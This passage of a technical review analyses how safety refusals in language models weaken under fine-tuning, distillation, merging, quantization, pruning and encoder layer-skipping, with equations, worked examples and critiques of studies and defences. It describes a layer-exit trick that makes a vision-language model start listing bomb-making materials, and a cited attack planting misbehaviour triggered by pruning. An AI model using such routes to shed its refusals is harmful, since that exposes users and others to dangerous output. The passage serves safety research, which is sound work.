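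The model currently gives token $i$ a probability of $s a_i + (1-s) b_i$. A training step changes the token's score by $\eta$ times the difference between $p_i$ and that probability. If safe and unsafe responses never share a next token, the change in $s$ is approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \eta\, s(1-s)\Big[(a-b)\cdot p \;-\; s\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets, the driving force, is positive if the training data resembles the model's safe responses more than its unsafe ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. The rebound force is negative when the model is mostly safe and positive when it is mostly unsafe, unless one kind of response is much more varied than the other.

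The sums of squares measure how narrow the responses are. $\sum a_i^2$ is 1 if every safe response starts with the same token and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely. For a model that is safe 90% of the time and has four equally likely unsafe openings, the rebound force with a single safe opening is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.25$, or about −0.88. With ten equally likely safe openings it is about −0.07, so the force on the model with varied refusals is roughly a thirteenth as strong.

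The rebound is one half of an ordinary training step and does not act by itself. The model can only give more probability to the tokens in the data by taking it from the tokens it currently produces. If the model has one standard refusal, most of that probability comes from the refusal's opening. If the data matches what the model already does, the other half of the step, the driving force, cancels the rebound exactly and the model does not change. Unlike the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues, the equation has no term for pretraining.

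The factor $s(1-s)$ slows the change when $s$ is close to 0 or 1. It is 0.25 for a model that is safe half the time but only 0.001 for one safe 99.9% of the time. A very safe model should therefore become less safe slowly at first and then faster.

The full equation adds up these effects over all positions in a response. It also includes a measure of how much training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on another, and assumes that this measure stays roughly stable during training.

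Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, after some general instruction tuning. They built four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. After safety tuning, they trained the models further on either unsafe responses or Alpaca. In both cases, models with narrower safety data lost safety faster, even when the models compared started from the same safety rate.

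The researchers say only that the results are consistent with the theory, because nobody can measure the two forces directly in a model of this size. They chose Alpaca to isolate the rebound, because data unrelated to safety should produce little driving force. But in the full equation both forces depend on the same measure of how strongly the training prompts affect harmful requests, so unrelated data should weaken both. The result could also have a simpler cause. A model trained on one template may have learned to refuse only by producing that template, so any training that makes those words less likely would remove its only way of refusing.

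Guo and colleagues' tests with extra safety data are loosely consistent with the prediction. After benign fine-tuning, Llama with 256 extra safety examples was less safe than Llama with none, while the version with 10,000 was safer than both. Ji and colleagues had found that models given more safety data lost their safety faster. The two studies used different data and models, and larger datasets are usually more varied, so the effects of size and variety are hard to separate.

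The rebound also happens in reverse. When Huang and colleagues trained models to misbehave and then trained them on harmless responses, the misbehaviour disappeared after a few steps.

They then looked for traces of training that had stopped affecting behaviour. They gave models different amounts of safety training, reversed it until each model's safety rate was back near its starting level, and then gave them safety data again. Models with more past safety training relearned faster, even though all of them had seemed equally unsafe, so the reversal had not simply returned them to their original state. This is better evidence of a surviving trace than the "I'm sorry" test, and it helps explain why Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples. Training models to misbehave left a similar trace, so a model that seems corrected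 may relapse quickly if someone trains it on bad data again.

### Distillation and reasoning training

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher generates responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the student on them with supervised fine-tuning. Developers often use this method to teach small models the step-by-step reasoning of large ones.

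A student model can learn refusals from its teacher only if the training prompts include some that the teacher refuses. If all the prompts are mathematics and programming problems, the training data contains no refusals, however reliably the teacher refuses harmful requests. This amounts to benign fine-tuning, so one would expect the same damage to the student's safety. Li and colleagues cite *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) as showing on a larger scale that post-training and distillation degrade safety. Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining, so a finding this general doesn't show which kinds of training cause the damage.

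Fine-tuning on mathematics data alone can weaken refusals. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the start to insert safety judgements into its own text, and it complied with almost no direct harmful requests. After they fine-tuned it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, its attack success rate rose to 20.75% unless the developer took precautions during and after the fine-tuning.

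Similarly, if reinforcement learning on reasoning problems rewards only correct final answers, the training does not penalize a model for becoming more willing to help with harm. The models in *Safety Tax*, for example, became less safe during reasoning training.

Reasoning may also weaken refusals by changing how a response starts. In the chat models of 2023 and 2024, refusals depended heavily on the first few words of the response. A reasoning model starts by analysing the request, so its refusal has to come after a long text that it has written itself. Nobody has shown that this explains the losses, but it fits Latif and colleagues' finding that the smaller Qwen3 models gave unsafe answers more often with reasoning switched on, even though the weights were the same.

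### Merging

Averaging the weights of two parents, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, with a mixing proportion $\alpha$ gives the merged model

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B.$$

Merging two models by taking a weighted average of their weights normally works only if both descend from the same model $\theta_0$, so that a given weight has a similar function in each. If $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$ and $\tau_B = \theta_B - \theta_0$ are the changes that training made to each parent's weights, the merged model is $\theta_0 + \alpha\tau_A + (1-\alpha)\tau_B$. It contains a scaled-down version of each parent's changes, including any that affect refusals.

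Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that merged models inherit a parent's lack of alignment along with its expertise. This may be because merging roughly averages the parents' margins on a request when the parents are close enough for the network to behave almost linearly between them. The numbers below are invented.

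| Margin | Safe parent | Unsafe parent | Equal merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to write a housebreaking guide | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Answering "Paris" | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The merged model complies with the harmful request and still correctly names the capital of France. The safe parent would need more than 60% of the weight for the merged model to refuse. If the unsafe parent's margin were −1, an equal merge of the two would still refuse. Adding more safe parents doesn't always help. An equal merge of two safe parents with margins of 2 and an unsafe parent with a margin of −5 has an average margin of about −0.3, so it still complies. How much an unsafe parent weakens refusals depends on both its share of the merge and how strongly it favours compliance.

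When people merge two specialist models, ordinary fine-tuning may already have weakened the refusals of both, even if nobody trained either to be harmful. Merging halves each specialist's changes and adds them together. If both sets of changes weaken refusals in the same way, the merged model is about as unsafe as its parents on average. If they weaken refusals in different ways, merging partly dilutes the damage. For the same reason, merging a damaged model with its aligned original can restore some of its refusals.

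Under this linear approximation, a merge of two models that both refuse a request will also refuse it. Real networks are only roughly linear, and the approximation gets worse the more the parent models differ, so safety tests on the parents can't replace a test of the merged model.

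## Pruning and quantization

Pruning shrinks a finished model by removing weights, and quantization does so by rounding them. Neither trains the model on new examples, so any refusals that disappear are a side effect. In tests, some 4-bit models refuse as often as the originals, while others seem to have lost most of their refusals.

### Four weights, rounded and pruned

Take a unit with four weights, 0.90, −0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. It multiplies each weight by one of its four inputs and adds up the results. To quantize the unit, an engineer chooses a grid of allowed values and moves each weight to the nearest one. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write this as

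$$Q(x) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x - z}{s}\right) + z,$$

where $s$ is the distance between neighbouring grid points and $z$ shifts the whole grid. With $s = 0.25$ and $z = 0$, the weights become 1.00, −0.50, 0.25 and 0. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, enough to label every grid point from −2.00 to 1.75, so the file needs only a short label for each weight plus the two constants.

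The simplest kind of pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning a quarter of the original unit's weights sets the 0.10 weight to zero and leaves the other three unchanged.

Suppose the unit's inputs are 2, 1, 2 and 1 on a piece of ordinary text, and 0, 0, 1 and 4 on a harmful request. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Weights | Output on ordinary text | Output on harmful request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
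| Original | 0.90, −0.60, 0.35, 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Rounded | 1.00, −0.50, 0.25, 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Pruned | 0.90, −0.60, 0.35, 0 | 1.90 | 0.35 |

Rounding moved every weight by 0.10. The four errors cancel on the ordinary text but add up on the harmful request. If this unit's output pushes the model towards refusing, that push is now two thirds weaker, and testing on ordinary text would not reveal the change. Pruning changes the output by 5% on the ordinary text and by more than half on the harmful request.

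More careful methods choose the rounded values so as to keep each layer's output close to the original. They minimize the reconstruction error

$$E = \lVert WX - Q(W)\,Q(X) \rVert_F^2,$$

where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $X$ contains its inputs on some calibration text. The formula adds up the squared differences between the old and new outputs. (If the engineer rounds only the weights, $Q(X)$ is just $X$.) Wee and colleagues used 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as calibration text. A harmful request that isn't in the calibration text adds nothing to $E$, so two quantized models can have the same error and refuse at very different rates. In the example, rounding has an error of zero on the ordinary text.

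A low error probably still protects refusals somewhat. Harmful requests use mostly the same words and grammar as other text, so a layer that is accurate on Wikipedia is unlikely to be very inaccurate on them.

### Quantized models that lost refusals

According to Wee and colleagues' summary, an early study by Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods* (2025), found that quantized models could return to unsafe behaviour while their perplexity stayed low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a low value suggests an undamaged model. On sensitive prompts, some quantized models switched back to the tokens the base model would have chosen.

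*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a developer could check the quality of a quantized model's writing and skip the safety tests. It compared 51 versions of six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most were stored at 2 to 8 bits per weight in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Another 11 were 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use calibration text. Each version answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. The main quality score was BERTScore, which measures how closely a response matches a reference answer in meaning.

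Kadadekar classed a version as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition, and seven of them were made with AWQ or GPTQ. The table gives the changes for those seven in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals, AWQ | Quality, AWQ | Refusals, GPTQ | Quality, GPTQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | +8.3 | −68.2 | +8.5 |
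| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −0.8 | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −1.5 | −12.3 | −0.3 |
| Phi-2 | – | – | −55.5 | +3.2 |

Every figure is consistent with a test of 220 prompts, so even the smallest of these losses is still about 27 responses. A developer who checked only quality would have approved all seven. Both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B also became less safe, but a quality check would have caught them because their quality collapsed too.

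The GGUF files did much better. No 4-bit GGUF file changed its model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, as judged by a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. Even at 3 bits, the largest change was 8.2 points, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. The number of bits alone therefore can't explain the losses.

Some of the difference may come from the software. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ models in others. Judging by the number of versions in each format, two of the six models seem to have had no full-precision baseline, so their AWQ and GPTQ versions were compared with an 8-bit GGUF file. The quality score of Llama-3.2-1B also rose by more than 8 points with both AWQ and GPTQ, though rounding shouldn't make a model write better. If the programs format prompts differently, that could change both quality and refusals. Zhao and colleagues found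 that leaving out even a few template tokens can make a model refuse less. This explanation is only a guess, but running the unquantized models in the same software as their 4-bit versions would test it.

The study also counts refusals in two ways, by matching refusal phrases and by using a judge, and the counts sometimes differ widely, by 65 points for a 4-bit GGUF file of Mistral-7B. A 3-bit file of Llama-3.2-1B, one of the nine hidden dangers, lost 13.6 points on what appears to be the phrase count but no more than 8.2 on the judge's count, which is below the threshold. Kadadekar reports that relabelling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, left all the classifications unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a loss below the threshold. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses appear in both counts.

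Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure within each model. All 36 pairs had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This is good evidence against a strong, general link between quality and safety, but it isn't evidence that they tend to move in opposite directions. Unrelated measures would nearly always give mixed signs too, just as six coin tosses produce both heads and tails 31 times out of 32.

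Looking inside the models did not help predict which would fail. The refusal direction in every quantized model was almost the same as in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Units that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other units, whether or not the model kept its refusals. An index based on the wording of refusals, such as how many different openings they had, did flag all the dangerous versions. However, Kadadekar chose its cut-offs using those same versions, and computing it requires the model's responses to harmful requests, which a developer could use to count the refusals directly.

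### Quantized models that kept them

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, studied models small enough for phones, workstations and other local devices. They gave 100 harmful prompts to six models, first at 16 bits and then at 8 and 4 bits, and detected refusals with a list of keywords. They report how many outcomes changed and how many of those changes were from refusal to compliance. The rest must have been from compliance to refusal.

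| Refusals out of 100 prompts | 8 bits: lost | 8 bits: gained | 4 bits: lost | 4 bits: gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In Li and colleagues' results, the six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46 at 4 bits, so the average attack success rate (ASR) fell by 2 points. These figures don't support their conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". Li and colleagues discuss only the lost refusals, which would make any disturbance look like damage, even if the models gained as many refusals as they lost.

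Some of the changes may also be errors by the judge. The keyword list includes "illegal" and "dangerous", so a harmful answer with a warning in it counts as a refusal, and the models could write only 64 tokens. A lost refusal may also matter more than a gained one if it involves a more dangerous request. Still, if rounding acts like random noise on decisions with narrow margins, we would expect changes in both directions.

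A study with a stricter judge found even less damage. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, used 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose judge scores how much harmful content a response contains. These are the ASRs for the four models that had no special safety modifications:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
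| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

None of the models gave more harmful answers at 4 bits, and their refusal rates rose by 0.4 to 3.5 points. The attack success rate also did not rise at 4 bits in the other two models, one with extra safety training and one with its refusals removed. Some of the apparent improvement may come from models writing less useful answers after quantization. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions barely changed, so the models had not simply become more cautious.

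Prosvirnin and colleagues also used the models' activations to estimate which words each layer was close to producing before the response began. At 4 bits, words associated with danger distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as before, except in Qwen3-1.7B. Words associated with complying became relatively more common on harmful prompts in all three Qwen models in the table. The researchers call this shift the main vulnerability of quantized models. The shift may be an early sign of weaker refusals, but these models did not become more harmful in this test.

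In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found no clear pattern either, though they tested only 10 harmful prompts. At 4 bits, two models refused one more prompt than before, one refused one fewer and three refused the same number. For one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, the "full-precision" model was already a 4-bit version, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of quantization.

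Older models could also keep their refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite *Decoding Compressed Trust*, in which Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. The much larger Qwen3.6-27B that Ferrara tested kept its refusals of directly harmful requests.

### Why the results differ

The quantization method may matter more than the number of bits. AWQ and GPTQ adjust the rounded weights to fit a sample of text, called calibration text. Li and colleagues and Prosvirnin and colleagues used NF4, which scales each weight and rounds it to one of 16 fixed levels without using any text. Llama-3.2-1B refused more often with NF4 in Li and colleagues' tests, but lost most of its refusals with AWQ and GPTQ in Kadadekar's. Fitting the weights to ordinary text might reduce accuracy on harmful requests. If so, adding harmful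 requests and refusals to the calibration text should reduce the loss of refusals. Researchers would first have to rule out the software problem in Kadadekar's comparison.

Rounding both the weights and the activations to 4 bits is much harsher than rounding the weights alone. When Wee and colleagues did this with simple rounding, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on 11 ordinary benchmarks fell from 68.0% to 34.9%, and its perplexity rose from about 7 to 118. A model this badly damaged can't reliably write refusals or anything else.

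Another possible explanation is that safety tuning makes changes too small for the grid to represent. Suppose tuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.35. With grid points 0.25 apart, both values round to 0.25, so quantization erases the change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Wee and colleagues, found that quantization could bring back up to 83% of the sensitive information that a model had been trained to forget. A similar effect may explain this result.

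But rounding preserves small changes on average. If many weights are spread evenly between grid points and tuning raises each of them by 0.05, one in five will cross the midpoint between two grid points. Each of those moves by a full 0.25, so the average change is still $0.25 \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.05$, with a lot of noise added. This fits Kadadekar's finding that the refusal direction hardly moved, but it fits the unlearning result less well, so the noise itself may sometimes cause the damage.

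Kaya found that real rounding errors can consistently make a model refuse more or consistently make it refuse less, depending on the model. Nobody has shown how to predict the direction without testing the model.

### Refusals after ordinary pruning

Li and colleagues also pruned their six models. They set the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights to zero, leaving only the output layer untouched, and did not retrain the models afterwards.

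| Refusals out of 100 prompts | 10% pruned: lost | 10% pruned: gained | 20% pruned: lost | 20% pruned: gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

At 10%, no model refused fewer prompts overall than it had originally. At 20%, the ASR rose by 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 4 for Llama-3.2-1B and 2 for Mistral-7B, and fell slightly for the others. Changes this small on 100 prompts could easily be different on another 100. Qwen's result is the most suggestive of a real effect, because the model stopped refusing seven prompts and started refusing only two.

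Li and colleagues attribute much of the variation to size, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama changed far more than the 8-billion-parameter one. But the 2-billion-parameter Gemma was more stable than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, so the model family seems to matter at least as much, perhaps because developers train refusals differently. Six models from five families are too few to separate the effects of size, architecture and safety tuning.

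The experiment did not measure ordinary ability after pruning, so it can't show whether refusals failed before anything else did. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, found heavier losses when they pruned more. They used Probe Pruning, which runs a small part of the input through a few layers and uses the results to decide which channels (inputs to a weight matrix) to skip. With 30% of the channels in selected layers pruned, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, refused only 38% of the harmful test prompts.

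### Are safety weights small?

Li and colleagues explain the lost refusals by saying that safety depends on small weights, which pruning by magnitude removes first. Huang and colleagues make the same argument and say that pruning methods treat safety pathways as noise. The idea is plausible because safety tuning is brief compared with pretraining and may change the weights only slightly. But a slightly changed weight can still be large. A weight that tuning moves from 0.90 to 0.91 remains among the largest in the example at the start of this section.

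Neither paper measured the size of the weights that refusals depend on. Li and colleagues measured changes in outcomes and the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They infer from the lost refusals that the removed weights must have been important for safety. By the same reasoning, the gained refusals suggest that small weights are just as important for compliance. Removing the smallest tenth of the weights did not lower the number of refusals in any of the six models, which is hard to explain if refusals depend heavily on those weights.

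Studies that located weights or units important for refusals don't support the claim either. Wei and colleagues scored each weight by the product of its size and its gradient, while Li and Kim favoured units with large outgoing weights. Both methods are biased towards large weights, so the results can't prove that safety weights are large. But the weights whose removal destroyed refusals in those experiments were not chosen for being small.

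Li and colleagues cite *Fewer Weights, More Problems* by Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) for the general claim that pruning degrades refusals. That paper describes a deliberate attack, in which someone prepares a model to misbehave once a user prunes it. It is a good reason to test models after pruning, but poor evidence of how pruning affects models that nobody has tampered with.

A better test would prune three copies of the same model, removing the smallest weights from one, the largest from another and the same number at random from the third. It would also have to match the copies for ordinary ability, because removing the largest weights would probably ruin the model. In a partial version of this test by Patel and colleagues, Llama-2 refused 32% of harmful prompts after random pruning and 38% after Probe Pruning. Random pruning also led to fewer refusals in the two newer models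 they tested. If criteria based on ordinary text singled out safety channels for removal, Probe Pruning should have done worse than random pruning. But Probe Pruning uses activations as well as weights, so the result doesn't settle the question for pruning by magnitude alone.

### Putting alignment into the quantization loss

If the usual objective ignores refusals, an obvious remedy is to change the objective. Wee and colleagues compare the quantized model's output probabilities, $p_Q$, with those of both the aligned model and its base model:

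$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, p_Q) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_Q).$$

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one. The second pushes it away from the base model with strength $\alpha$, which was 0.75 in the main tests. Wee and colleagues calculate the first term over the 500 tokens to which the aligned model assigns the highest probabilities, and the second over the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two reference models. The optimizer adjusts a transformation that rescales and rotates the weights before rounding, rather than changing the weights directly.

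With $\alpha = 1$ and the whole vocabulary included, the loss simplifies to

$$L = -\sum_y \big(p_{\text{aligned}}(y) - p_{\text{base}}(y)\big)\log p_Q(y) + \text{constant}.$$

The loss rewards the quantized model for raising the probability of tokens that tuning made more likely, such as one that went from 0.2 to 0.9, and penalizes it for raising the probability of tokens that tuning made less likely. Tokens whose probability did not change during tuning do not affect the loss.

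This version of the loss can reward the quantized model for overshooting the aligned one, although Wee and colleagues say it is lowest when the two match exactly. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the aligned model and 0.2 and 0.8 in the base model. The loss keeps falling as the quantized model lowers the second token's probability from 0.1 towards zero, and it has no minimum. Rewarding overshoot probably contributes to the instability Wee and colleagues saw at $\alpha = 1$, where perplexity exceeded 69,000 with the whole vocabulary. Restricting the second term to the 500 tokens that differ most kept perplexity near 8.4.

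The table below shows results for models with both weights and activations at 4 bits. The middle row is OSTQuant, the strongest conventional method in the comparison, which uses the same kind of transformation but has no term for the base model. Each cell gives the safety score followed by average accuracy on the 11 ordinary benchmarks.

| Safety / ordinary accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
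| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned model, 16 bits | 62.6 / 68.0 | 50.0 / 62.3 | 69.4 / 68.7 |
| OSTQuant, 4 bits | 57.5 / 65.3 | 48.9 / 60.2 | 66.5 / 67.0 |
| With alignment loss, 4 bits | 60.1 / 65.5 | 49.7 / 59.1 | 66.8 / 66.4 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the new loss reversed about half of the drop in safety score that OSTQuant had caused. For the other two models, it raised the safety score by less than a point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about as much. Wee and colleagues also tried several values of $\alpha$ and several numbers of tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, and they report the settings that did best. The scores varied irregularly across settings. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 instead of 0.75, the safety score was 58.1, only slightly above OSTQuant's.

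Optimizing Llama-2-7B with this method took about 26 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished model runs at the same speed. However, the method requires the base model, which some developers don't publish.

The safety score comes from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as health, crime and privacy. A model can answer these questions correctly and still comply with a harmful request. On offensive language, the base Llama-3.1 scored 69.4% and the aligned version 56.8%, so moving away from the base model doesn't always improve the score. Wee and colleagues also measured the ASR on harmful requests for Qwen2-7B, where their method had the lowest rate of those tested. Their calibration text was still Wikipedia, so the loss preserves whatever tuning changed in the model's predictions on encyclopedia articles, and any benefit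 to refusals is indirect.

Perplexity was a good guide to safety among the conventional methods, although the paper mainly argues that it is a poor one. Across the four better conventional methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score rose consistently from 51.6 to 57.5 as perplexity fell from 9.2 to 8.3. Reducing the ordinary error therefore protects at least this kind of safety knowledge. The alignment term adds further protection, since it gave the highest safety score at a slightly worse perplexity.

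### Patching after quantization

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed Q-resafe, which quantizes the model and then fine-tunes it on selected safety data to restore the original model's behaviour. Its objective is therefore more closely related to refusals than a loss computed on Wikipedia text.

Wee and colleagues object that patching comes too late, because quantization has already discarded information without regard to safety. They also object that patching requires the developer to collect data and train the model again, which quantizing a finished model was meant to avoid. They add that Q-resafe rounds only the weights and keeps some of them at higher precision, which reduces the savings in memory and speed.

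These are good arguments about the resources late repairs require, but they don't show that late repairs fail. Wee and colleagues did not test Q-resafe, so there is no comparison of how much harmful behaviour each method leaves. Late repairs can also take little data. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore refusals after fine-tuning had removed them, and a quantized model that still has nearly the same refusal direction might need equally few. Patching late also lets developers test and correct the model they will release. The alignment loss works on a transformed model before the final rounding, which can still introduce new errors.

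### Sparing the channels that matter for refusals

Patel and colleagues tried to prevent the damage from pruning by reserving some channels for safety. Their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, builds on Probe Pruning, which chooses channels while the model is running. Probe Pruning scores each channel by the size of its weights and how active it is, then keeps the channels with the highest scores.

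Patel and colleagues first recorded how active each channel was on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. When new prompts arrive, the method turns the current activity into a distribution $p$ and compares it with the recorded distributions, $q_{\text{harm}}$ and $q_{\text{safe}}$. It treats the input as harmful if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{\text{safe}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{\text{harm}}) \ge \tau,$$

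that is, if the activity is closer to the harmful pattern by at least a margin $\tau$. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, but describes this rule.) For a harmful input, the method first keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels. It fills the remaining places by the usual score. For any other input it prunes normally, so the protection shouldn't affect most ordinary requests.

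At 30% pruning, the method raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 38% to 57%. Patel and colleagues also treated the unpruned model's decisions as correct and measured how often the pruned model accepted a request it should have refused:

| Wrongly accepted requests | Probe Pruning | Alignment-aware version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 15% pruned | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 30% pruned | 31.3% | 25.4% |
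| Qwen2.5-14B, 15% pruned | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 30% pruned | 16.9% | 9.2% |

The method nearly halved the errors in Qwen at 30% pruning but removed less than a fifth of them in Llama. The pruned Llama still wrongly accepts a quarter of such requests, which makes it much less safe than the original. Patel and colleagues compared the methods at equal compute and found that models pruned with theirs refused more often, so the improvement doesn't come from pruning less. Their accuracy figures measure whether the model refuses the right prompts, not how well it performs ordinary tasks after pruning.

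The remaining errors could come from either step. The method gives no extra protection to a harmful prompt that it mistakes for a harmless one, and disguised requests may be the hardest to recognize. It may also protect the wrong channels. Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include those that produce refusals, but a channel could be active because it represents the subject of the request. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the attention heads that best distinguished harmful requests were not the ones refusals depended on most. Choosing channels by how much removing them reduces refusals, instead of by their activity, would test whether the same compute could preserve more refusals.

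## Skipped layers, added image encoders and expert routing

Pruning and quantization change a network's weights. Engineers can also leave the weights alone and change which parts of the network run, or attach a new part. Safety tuning done on the original network may not carry over to the modified one.

### From picture to answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, consists of an image encoder with 24 layers, a small network called the projector and a language model, Vicuna-7B. The projector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words, and the language model reads these together with the user's question. If $e_l$ is the encoder's output after layer $l$, $P$ is the projector and $e_T$ stands for the vectors of the text, then the model draws its answer from

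$$\pi\big(y \mid P(e_{23}),\, e_T\big).$$

LLaVA normally uses the output of its image encoder's second-to-last layer, layer 23. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) stopped the encoder at an earlier layer $l$ and gave the language model the projected output of that layer, $P(e_l)$. The projector accepts this output because every encoder layer's output has the same dimensions. This early exit applies only to the encoder, and the language model still runs all 32 of its layers with unchanged weights. Some newer designs use several encoder layers at once to improve reasoning.

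The researchers paired harmful requests with harmless pictures. LLaVA normally refused a request for bomb-making instructions paired with a photo of a city skyline, but it began to list materials when the picture's vectors were taken from layer 15. LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision, both from 2024, also gave harmful answers to requests they normally refused.

The refusals are unlikely to be in the image encoder's skipped layers, because the encoder doesn't receive the question and the safety training that Bachu and colleagues describe changes only the language model. *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), the university's press release, suggests otherwise by quoting the senior researcher as saying that some skipped layers are "essential for preventing unsafe outputs". The paper by Bachu and colleagues has a better explanation of why skipping layers weakens refusals.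 The projector and the language model were trained on the output of layer 23, so the output of layer 15 is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from their training inputs. The language model combines these unfamiliar vectors with the words of the question, which may move its activations into a region that safety tuning didn't cover. It can still answer fluently because the whole request is in the text and the picture is irrelevant. Bachu and colleagues measured answers and not activations, so this explanation is an inference from the model's behaviour.

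### Layer-wise Clip-PPO

Their remedy is standard RLHF, except that it uses the vectors from layer $l$ in place of those from layer 23. They first trained a reward model, based on GPT-2, on about 160,000 prompts with human preferences between responses. They then gave LLaVA harmful requests with harmless pictures and trained it on the reward model's scores for its responses, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

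A further network predicts the score that the current model should expect. The advantage $A$ is the amount by which a response beats that prediction, so it should be positive for a refusal and negative for a harmful answer. The algorithm compares the model being trained with its version from the previous round:

$$K = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid P(e_l), e_T)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid P(e_l), e_T)}.$$

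It then minimizes the loss

$$\max\big(-KA,\; -\mathrm{clip}(K,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function moves $K$ to the nearest value between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a refusal has an advantage of 2. Making the refusal 20% more likely lowers the loss from −2 to −2.4. Making it 50% more likely gives −3 for the first term and −2.4 for the second, and the loss is the larger of the two, so the bigger step gains nothing. For a harmful answer with an advantage of −2, the gain likewise stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping keeps a few unusual scores from changing the model drastically.

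This is standard proximal policy optimization (PPO), except that it uses $e_l$. The encoder and projector stay frozen, and training updates only a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the language model. In effect, the language model learns to refuse when it receives vectors from layer $l$.

Bachu and colleagues say that the method ensures a reduction in harm at the chosen layer. They rely on a theorem by Schulman and colleagues (2015), which gives a lower bound on the expected reward $J$ of the new model:

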